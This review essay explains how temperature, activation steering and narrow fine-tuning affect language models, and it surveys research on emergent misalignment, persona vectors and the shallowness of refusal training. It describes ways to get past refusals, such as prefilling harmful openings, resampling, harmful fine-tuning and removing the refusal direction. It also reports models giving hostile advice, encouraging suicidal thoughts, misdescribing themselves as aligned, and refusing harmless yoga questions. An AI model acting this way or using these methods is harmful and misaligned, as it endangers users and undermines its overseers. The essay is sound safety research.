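# Sampling Settings, Activation Steering and Fine-Tuning as Routes to Harmful Personas in Language Models

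## How language models choose words, and the three levers that change their behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict text from books, web pages and code. They then train it again to reply like a polite, helpful assistant that turns down some requests, such as those for help with a crime. People can change this default behaviour.

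Three kinds of intervention can change a language model's behaviour without changing the user's question. Someone can alter the rule that picks each word from the model's predictions, add numbers to the model's internal state while it runs (activation steering), or train the model a little further on a small set of bad examples (narrow fine-tuning). After any of these, the model may help with things it used to refuse, or it may give hostile or deceptive answers to innocent questions, sometimes in what looks like the voice of a different character. Researchers disagree about what has happened inside the model in such cases, partly because they have measured different things.

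### From text to the next token

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for readers outside machine learning, describes how the model chooses each token. The network turns the text so far into a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position. It multiplies the vector at the last position by a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score, or logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with length, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of twenty tokens.

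Temperature enters at the softmax step. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the model's own probabilities stand. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two limits: as $T$ falls towards zero, all the probability gathers on the top-scoring token, and as $T$ grows without bound, every token becomes equally likely.

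In between, the formula replaces the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities with its $T$-th root. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an unfinished sentence about rainbows, where the obvious next word is "light". At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, a ratio of about 76 to 1. At temperature 3, they have 34.4% and 8.1%, a ratio of a little over 4, which is the cube root of 76. The ranking stays the same, but the total probability of the six candidate words in the example falls from 99.9% to 54%, and the other 46% is spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

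Holtzman and colleagues call that remainder the "unreliable tail": tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, that together carry enough weight to derail a text into gibberish. Truncation sampling cuts the tail off before the draw. The common decoding rules are these:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it involves no chance at all, and its output tends to be repetitive.
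- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

With the last three, the decoder rescales the surviving probabilities so that they sum to one, then draws a token at random. The rules give very different results when the temperature is high. In the rainbow sentence at temperature 3, top-p raises "light" only to 38.2%, because the distribution is so flat that many tokens are needed to reach the threshold. Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9%, and "sunlight", at 19.1%. Nguyen and colleagues also gave school mathematics problems to Mistral 7B, a small open model. At temperature 1.5, it solved none with temperature alone, 0.68% with top-p and 18.42% with min-p.

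Truncation therefore makes high temperature usable, for good purposes and bad. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that a flatter distribution makes continuations other than a refusal more likely, and truncation can keep those continuations coherent. Because sampling is random, the same model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time, so a single answer is weak evidence and most studies report rates.

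### The residual stream and activation steering

Sampling settings act after the network has finished its calculation, whereas steering acts during it. Modern language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers pass information along. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents that token. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and the logits are computed from the stream's final state.

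The same holds for anything an experimenter adds by hand. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, write the operation as

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $x$ is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. The later layers process the altered stream as they would any other. The weights, the learned numbers that define the model, stay as they were, and the effect ends when the experimenter stops adding the vector.

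The usual way to find $v$ is a difference of means. An experimenter runs the model on pairs of texts, one showing some property and one showing its absence or opposite, records the activations at one layer, and averages the differences. In the notation of *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), lightly simplified,

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_+,\,x_-)\in D}\big[A(x_+) - A(x_-)\big]$$

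where $D$ is the set of pairs and $A$ is the activation at the last token of each text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, for example one expressing love and one expressing hate. Averaging over many pairs should wash out whatever is peculiar to any one of them, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls this version simple and well supported. When the property is a character trait, the result is a persona vector, the subject of Anthropic's *Persona vectors*.

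A second source is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Because so few entries are active at once, many of them tend to activate on a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. Researchers call these entries features and steer with one by adding its direction to the stream. A feature's label comes from the texts that activate it, so researchers have to run an experiment to find out what the model does when they force the feature on.

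The third source is a random draw, in which an experimenter picks a direction at random and rescales it to length one. The resulting vector stands for no concept, so it serves as a control. If it has the same effect as a vector labelled "cruelty", then the concept of cruelty does not explain the effect.

The value of $\alpha$ means little by itself. Korznikov and colleagues use vectors of length one and set the strength in proportion to the average size of the activations at that layer. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves each vector at whatever length the subtraction produced, so the same $\alpha$ can have a weak effect in one study and a strong effect in the other. Korznikov and colleagues also steer on the tokens of both prompt and answer, while *Steering Awareness* steers only at the end of the prompt. Even the same vector can have different effects because, as *Activation-Conditioned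 Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, the outcome depends on the model's state when the vector is added and on how the remaining layers process the result. Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The trainer supplies pairs of prompts and desired answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights step by step to make each answer more probable given its prompt. The procedure is the same whether the answers are good medical advice or bad. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model and produces a new copy as big as the old one. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a less demanding method, low-rank adapters, that many later studies use. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction $BA$, so the model computes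 with $W_0 + BA$. $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, can be as low as one or two. A square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while a rank-two correction to it has about 49,000. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and shrank the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

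The adapter works somewhat like steering. At rank one, $B$ is a single column, so the adapter adds one fixed direction to the matrix's output, by an amount that depends on the input. But training chooses the direction, and once the trainer merges the correction into the weights, it affects every later conversation without anyone having to reapply it.

### What training contributes, and what a persona is

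Most of a model's training is pre-training, in which it learns to predict how documents continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that this requires the model to represent people. To continue a story in which two colleagues want the same job, for example, it has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The resulting base model can continue a politician's speech or a forum argument, and it can write a villain's lines as readily as a nurse's.

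Post-training is everything after pretraining. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights so that the assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. This includes safety training, which aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave well.

In this literature, a persona is a consistent character that a model's text expresses, with its own tone, values and aims. The Assistant persona is the helpful character that post-training makes the default. A latent persona is one that the model can express but does not show in ordinary use. These terms describe behaviour, so someone who attributes a hostile persona to a model is predicting that it will give hostile answers to many unrelated questions, with similar attitudes behind them. That prediction can be wrong, and it implies nothing about whether the machine has a mind or feels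 hostility. Marks and colleagues separate the persona from the machine by comparing the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story.

According to *The Persona Selection Model*, post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants rather than a single coherent one, and chance and context affect which one appears. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow kinds of bad data and compared how the resulting models behaved with how they described themselves. Some behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others produced harmful output but identified as aligned AI systems. The second group may be too inconsistent to count as having a persona, or their persona may include a false account of itself.

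### Harmful compliance and unprompted misalignment

The studies of all three levers count two different kinds of bad answer. One is harmful compliance, which is real help with a request that the model should refuse. For example, a user asks for a letter that will trick an elderly neighbour out of her savings, and the model politely drafts it and adds a note on tone. The model still sounds like a helpful assistant, but it has failed to refuse.

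Unprompted misalignment is a hostile, deceptive or dangerous answer to a question that did not ask for harm. Suppose a user asks how to thank a colleague for covering a shift, and the model advises taking credit for her work because people exist to be used. The request contained nothing to refuse, so the answer suggests that the model's character has changed.

Broad misalignment and compliance with harmful requests can occur separately. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. This is called emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning on harmful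 or wrong examples. Models trained this way typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to accept such requests did not show the broad misalignment.

Neither measure is enough to identify the cause. A model that agrees to help a swindler may have taken on a malicious character, or it may only have failed to refuse. A stray hostile sentence may not reflect any character if it appears in the half-garbled output of a model sampled at too high a temperature or steered too strongly. The same attitudes repeated across unrelated questions are much better evidence of a change in character.

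The percentages from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable either. Korznikov and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests and decoded greedily. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) labelled every reply safe or unsafe, and incoherent replies counted as safe. Betley and colleagues asked their models eight open questions and sampled at temperature 1. GPT-4o scored each reply for harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers filtered out incoherent replies. The different treatment of incoherent replies can by itself double a figure. If 50 of 100 replies are incoherent and 10 are harmful, the rate is 10% when the incoherent replies count as safe and 20% when the researchers discard them.

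Each lever might bring out harmful text in one of three ways. First, the model may have learned hostile characters from its pre-training text, and the intervention selects one of them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a leading explanation for emergent misalignment, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports it with directions found in a model before any fine-tuning. Second, the intervention may weaken only refusal, so that the same obliging assistant now complies with harmful requests too. Third, the intervention may create the behaviour itself, by teaching the model something new or by disrupting its calculations, with no hostile character there beforehand.

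## The view that training selects one character from many

On the selection view, a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, including cruel and dishonest ones, and these stay available after post-training makes the Assistant the default. Changing the sampling rule, the activations or the weights can then bring one of them out.

This is a much stronger claim than the undisputed one that models can write villains. If the view is right, a model's bad answers after an intervention should be consistent with one another, because they come from a character whose traits the model learned together.

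### From simulators to persona selection

*Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, presents an early version of this idea. It distinguishes the rule a model has learned from the things that rule can produce. The laws of physics govern both people, who have goals, and rocks, which have none, but the laws themselves have no goals. Similarly, a model that has learned how text continues can produce a character with aims that the model itself does not have. The essay calls the model a simulator and its characters simulacra.

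Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this view to chatbots. They compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. The chatbot keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each exchange narrows the range. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions agrees to think of an object but does not settle on one. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier replies, and if the player regenerates that answer, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Character works the same way on their account, so a hostile reply does not show that a hostile character was there from the start of the conversation. They also reject the common view that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training) expose what a model is really like. They argue that a base model has no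 true voice of its own, and that it can support unpleasant characters because its training text contains such people.

Marks and colleagues turned the idea into an account of training. To predict what a training example will do, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer to that question. Training then makes the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest form of the account, which they think is somewhat too strong for the evidence, fine-tuning works roughly like Bayesian updating. In symbols,

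$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

where $c$ is a candidate character, $D$ is the set of training examples, and $y_i$ is the answer to question $x_i$.

This could take little data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious character starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and is 50 times as likely as the helpful one to insert a security hole into someone's code. Two such examples multiply the odds by 2,500, to about 5 to 2 in favour of the malicious character. A third character, who is malicious about code and kind about everything else, explains the examples equally well, so the choice between the two malicious characters depends on their starting probabilities. These favour the broadly malicious one, because human writing contains few people who are malicious only about code.

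Owain Evans, who directs the non-profit Truthful AI and co-wrote the study that discovered emergent misalignment, makes much the same argument in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. He adds that the argument does not fully explain why neural networks generalise here, because they can also learn very specific, almost memorised habits.

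Two results he describes are hard to explain without something like selection. In one, his team fine-tuned a model on about 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as tastes in music, that each fit many people but together fit only Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views. The researchers had kept politics out of the data, so those views must have come from pre-training. In the other, the team kept the insecure code but changed the user's message to request it for a computer security class. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. A helpful teacher would also write that code for a class, so it is no longer evidence of malice.

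Evans's explanation has changed. In his April 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) proposed that training gave the model an incentive to be malicious about code and put no pressure on it to stay aligned elsewhere. By the 80,000 Hours interview, which Qureshi (2026) dates to 30 June and 1 July 2026, he gave characters a much larger role. He guesses that misaligned models recombine pieces of characters from pre-training, so the same model sometimes answers as the old helpful persona and sometimes as one of several bad ones. He also doubts that current models have much agency outside their personas, though the pursuit of high scores in training may be an exception. This is a weaker position than the view that the network already contains one complete malicious character.

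### Persona vectors

Behaviour alone cannot show how a model represents a character, so researchers turned to activations. Chen and colleagues (2025), the team behind Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, worked out a largely automatic way to find a direction for a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

1. The experimenter writes contrasting instructions, some telling the model to show the trait and some telling it to show the opposite.
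2. The model answers the same ordinary questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. The experimenter throws out answers that did not follow the instruction or make little sense.
4. For each remaining answer, the experimenter records the residual stream at one layer and averages it over the tokens of the answer.
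5. The persona vector is the difference between the two group means, $v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$.

The vector is an average over the model's own answer, so it reflects the model's state while writing in character. The simpler method takes its vector from the last token of a ready-made text, which captures the model's state after reading.

Researchers can then use the vector to steer or monitor the model. Steering adds the vector to the residual stream. Monitoring leaves the stream unchanged and measures how far the activations already point along the vector, by dividing the dot product $h \cdot v$ by the length of $v$. A high reading on the sycophancy vector, for example, means the model may be flattering the user instead of giving a straight answer.

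Chen and colleagues tried this on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports that the evil vector led to unethical proposals, the sycophancy vector to lavish praise, and the hallucination vector to invented facts, including a recipe for a Martian soup. The team also used the vectors to search real chat data for examples that would push a model towards a trait in training, and found some that neither people nor a judge model had flagged. Steering against a trait after training reduced it but made the model less capable.

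Marks and colleagues point out that system prompts, examples in the conversation and fine-tuning can all raise or lower a trait by moving a model along the same vectors. This result is important for the selection view because it means that fine-tuning a model into sycophancy has something in common, internally, with asking it to play a sycophant. They also report that the evil vector breaks down into SAE features for things like psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, each of which activates on pre-training text of that kind. This supports the idea that the vector originates in pre-training. It also suggests that "evil" is made up of separate components, which fits Evans's remixing account.

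### The Assistant axis

Each persona vector represents one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to map the whole range of characters and find the Assistant's place in it. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive mind. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model rated how fully the model played the role in each answer. The researchers dropped the answers in which it did not play the role and averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

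They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the extreme of the second group, while on the other main directions it was somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis directly as

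$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\bar{h}_r$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself and $R$ is the set of fully played roles.

Steering along $a$ changes how consistently a model identifies as an AI assistant. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, an unsteered Qwen named the laboratory that built it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Under similar steering, Llama invented human and non-human identities about equally often, while Gemma more often invented non-human ones. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, but none of the characters described here is hostile.

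The link with harm is weaker. The researchers tested 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question alone. Steering towards the Assistant cut the rate substantially. The steered models sometimes refused, but more often they gave a harmless answer to a related question. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate only slightly. These results cover only compliance with harmful requests, so they do not show whether the models would turn hostile when asked something innocent.

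In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first turn was from the Assistant persona, the more often the second answer was harmful, but the correlation was moderate (between 0.39 and 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so the harm depended on the character as well as the distance. A model that leaves the Assistant persona can take on a harmful character or one of many harmless ones.

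Models can also move along the axis when no one edits their activations. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the Assistant when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, but it predicted the change since the previous reply poorly. This fits Shanahan and colleagues' comparison of a model to an improvising performer, who works out the part again at each cue. When Lu and colleagues kept activations from falling below a typical value on the axis, harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on their capability tests.

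Part of the axis exists before post-training. The researchers took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the matching base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". The steered completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. It seems that the Assistant developed from helpful human characters already present in the base models, and that post-training added the knowledge that it is an AI.

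### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

Chen and colleagues chose their traits in advance, and Lu and colleagues chose their roles, so both could find directions only for the traits or roles they had listed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) instead identified a direction from the changes that fine-tuning made inside the model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in one of eight other fields, such as health, law or car maintenance. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for the internal changes.

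The autoencoder had about 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text. Wang and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 evaluation questions and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 in turn, keeping the strength low enough that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They found ten features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when amplified and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when suppressed. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature, and it was active in every misaligned model they examined. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature also activates on pre-training documents that quote morally questionable characters.

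This is good evidence of cause, because the intervention works in both directions. Amplifying the feature produces the behaviour with no fine-tuning at all, and suppressing it reduces the behaviour in models whose weights still carry the bad training. (A few hundred harmless training examples also reversed the misalignment.)

Wang and colleagues found a hint of the same thing in a model's written reasoning. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for bad answers. Afterwards, it sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". This happened in fewer than one in ten cases, but more often than in models rewarded for correct advice.

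They also tested models that had never had safety training. A "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, scored 7% on their misalignment measure. Its bad answers fell into a few narrow areas, and it did not seem malicious in general. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary GPT-4o did. So a model can lack refusal without being hostile, and training on bad advice can make it hostile even if it already lacks refusal. This is evidence against explaining emergent misalignment by the loss of refusal alone. However, Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's helpful-only models had some malicious tendencies that nobody had intended, so training a model to comply with everything may itself affect its character.

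### Persona vectors during pre-training

All these directions came from finished models or from comparisons with them. If post-training created the directions, there were no earlier characters for it to select. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this by looking for persona vectors in OLMo-3 7B while it was still learning to predict text. The developers of this open model released copies saved at many points during training, and the researchers used 17 of them. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a malicious or a kind man called Alex and had the model continue an everyday situation involving him.

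Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training, or roughly 13 billion tokens out of six trillion. The representations may have formed earlier, but the method could not extract them until the model could write coherent text in character. A usable vector for evil appeared early, perhaps because evil is common online and simple to express, while humour was barely steerable by the end of pre-training. As controls, the researchers tried random vectors of the same size and vectors computed from the same answers with the labels shuffled. Both left the trait scores almost unchanged, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger.

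The researchers then added vectors from the base model to the fully post-trained OLMo-3 Instruct, and it still showed more of the trait. Vectors from later in pre-training generally worked better. The earliest vectors also worked, although their cosine similarity to those from the end of pre-training was only about 0.3 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones 0). Post-training weakened the evil and sycophancy vectors but did not remove them. Most of the weakening happened during direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. These results are the most direct evidence that the directions predate safety training, because the researchers computed the vectors from copies of the model that had not yet had any.

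The effects were modest, though. On the finished base model, the vector from the main method raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100. The scores varied so widely that the average probably reflects a minority of very nasty continuations among many ordinary ones. The result also held only partly for a second model, Apertus 8B. Evil vectors from the first 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version, and only those from near the end worked. A direction that forms early therefore does not always last, but the main conclusion still holds because even the late vectors came from before post-training.

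### From a direction to a dormant character

To show that a hostile character lies dormant in a model, researchers have to find a direction in the model's activations and show that pushing along it changes behaviour. The new behaviour also has to reflect the same values and aims across unrelated questions. Finally, for the character to count as dormant, the model has to be able to reach that state without an experimenter editing its activations. Studies so far establish that such directions exist and affect behaviour, but the evidence for the other two points is much more limited.

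An activation direction for a harmful trait is weak evidence by itself that the model is holding back a harmful character. A model must represent cruelty somehow to recognise it in a story or refuse a cruel request. The persona-vector method also begins by telling the model to be evil, so it captures what the model does when it follows that instruction.

There is also no single direction for evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector in three ways, using descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. All three vectors steered the model, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5, and they brought out different kinds of evil. The description vector produced more attacks by people whose pride was hurt, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism. If the model held one complete evil character, the three methods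 should have found roughly the same direction. The researchers call "persona" a useful but imprecise abstraction and limit their analysis to single traits.

The evidence on consistency is also mixed. Weckauff and colleagues question how consistent the misaligned persona is, because some of the fine-tuned models they studied behaved harmfully while describing themselves as aligned. Evans's mixture of personas fits that finding better than a single character does.

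Lu and colleagues found that conversation alone can move a model away from the Assistant. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. But Evans told 80,000 Hours that such shifts mostly affect weaker, older models, because companies have worked hard to keep the Assistant consistent. He also warned that steering may produce behaviour that does not reflect how the model normally acts. For instance, steering a model towards politeness may not have the same result as asking it to be polite.

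Interpretability tools may also bias the evidence towards this view. Marks and colleagues raise this concern about their own evidence, because features that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it learns later, so researchers would mostly find the reused ones. The problem is worse for the toxic persona feature, because Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pre-training text, so it would have had no separate feature for anything entirely new that fine-tuning created.

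Post-training may also do more than refine a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one, and had the model complete the user's sentence about how the coin landed. In one case it picked the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The base model's odds were generally near even. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. This does not fit neatly with the idea of a neutral simulator that voices one character at a time. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short summary of the work, leaves open how complete the account is and whether it will hold for models with longer and more intensive post-training.

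There is strong evidence that models learn harmful traits during pre-training and that later interventions can draw on them. The evidence is much weaker that models already contain complete characters other than the Assistant before those interventions.

### What the view predicts for each lever

If a model keeps several characters available, as Shanahan and colleagues propose, sampling a new answer to the same prompt should occasionally produce a different character. An unlikely word near the start of a reply could commit the model to a hostile character. Because each token depends on those before it, hostility should then fill the rest of the answer rather than appear in stray sentences. Raising the temperature makes such a start more likely. If a helpful opening has a probability of 99.9% and a hostile one 0.1%, a temperature of 2 raises the hostile opening to about 3%. But a higher temperature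 also makes other unlikely characters and typing errors more likely, and it keeps disrupting the text after the hostile character has appeared. If the view is right, moderate temperatures should therefore produce a small number of coherent hostile answers, and high temperatures mostly noise. Greedy decoding should nearly always produce the Assistant, unless the prompt or earlier training has already made another character the most likely.

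On this view, adding a vector for cruelty should make a model's answers to harmless questions cruel, adding one for flattery should make them flattering, and subtracting either vector should reduce its trait. Random vectors of the same size should have none of these effects, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues found for the four traits they studied. If random vectors made a model hostile across unrelated questions, that would be strong evidence against the view, but merely making it comply with harmful requests would not be, because a model can comply without any change of character.

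For fine-tuning, the view predicts that a few examples can be enough to bring out a character, and that the model will acquire traits nobody trained it to have, provided they go together with the trained ones in human writing. It also predicts that the apparent motive behind an example matters more than its content, as it did when users asked for the insecure code. Its most demanding prediction is that if bad characters come from the pre-training text, changing that text should change which characters later training brings out. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues that comes close to testing this. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pre-training data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

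## The view that refusal fails while the character stays the same

A simpler explanation needs no second character. On this view, post-training produces a helpful assistant with a thin refusal mechanism on top, and sampling settings, activation steering and fine-tuning can each break that mechanism. The same assistant then helps with a harmful request as it would with any other.

This explanation is attractive because it requires only refusal to fail, and researchers have found two reasons why refusal might fail easily. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and refusal in open chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream.

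### Safety training and the first few tokens

When a safety-trained model refuses a request, it usually does so in its opening words. For *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two open chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

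The researchers then tested the base versions of both models, which had no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers forced the answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help. Developers could therefore make a model look safe by making refusal openings more likely and changing almost nothing else.

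To find out whether safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model along the same harmful answers. At each position $k$ they computed the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D_k = \sum_{t} p_k(t)\,\log\frac{p_k(t)}{q_k(t)}$$

Here $p_k(t)$ and $q_k(t)$ are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model assign to token $t$, given the same question and the same first $k-1$ tokens of the answer. The divergence is zero where the two distributions are identical. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment.

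The arithmetic of text generation allows this. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a question $x$ is a product,

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the whole product is close to zero, even if the second factor is still close to one. Ordinary training also does little to change the second factor. People who write example answers do not start explaining a crime and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what would come next.

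Anything that gets the model past its opening words should therefore lead it to give the rest of a harmful answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57% with 40 tokens. Repeated sampling can also get past a refusal by chance. If a model fails to open with a refusal only once in 100 tries, someone who samples 100 answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one that doesn't open with a refusal. Fine-tuning the Llama model on 100 harmful examples raised its harmful compliance from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, and the first few tokens changed the most.

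These are correlations, but the researchers also intervened. They fine-tuned the Llama model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after a five-token harmful start, and from 54.9% to 11.3% under varied sampling settings. The extra refusals may have made the model safer in other ways too, so this result does not isolate depth as the cause. In a more specific test, the researchers repeated the harmful fine-tuning with a strong penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens and a weak one for later tokens. Harmful compliance reached 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the damage depended on changes to those first few tokens.

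The models in these experiments are now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites the 2024 work for this, so it shows that the idea is widely accepted but adds little new evidence for it.

### The refusal direction

The other mechanism concerns the model's internal state before it writes anything. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model, they used the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions to find a refusal direction. They then removed that direction from the residual stream:

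$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}x)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how far the activation $x$ points along it. Subtracting the component along $\hat{r}$ leaves the part of $x$ at right angles to it unchanged. Adding a steering vector instead moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not the direction was active.

The models largely stopped refusing when the direction was removed. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies that a judge model labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

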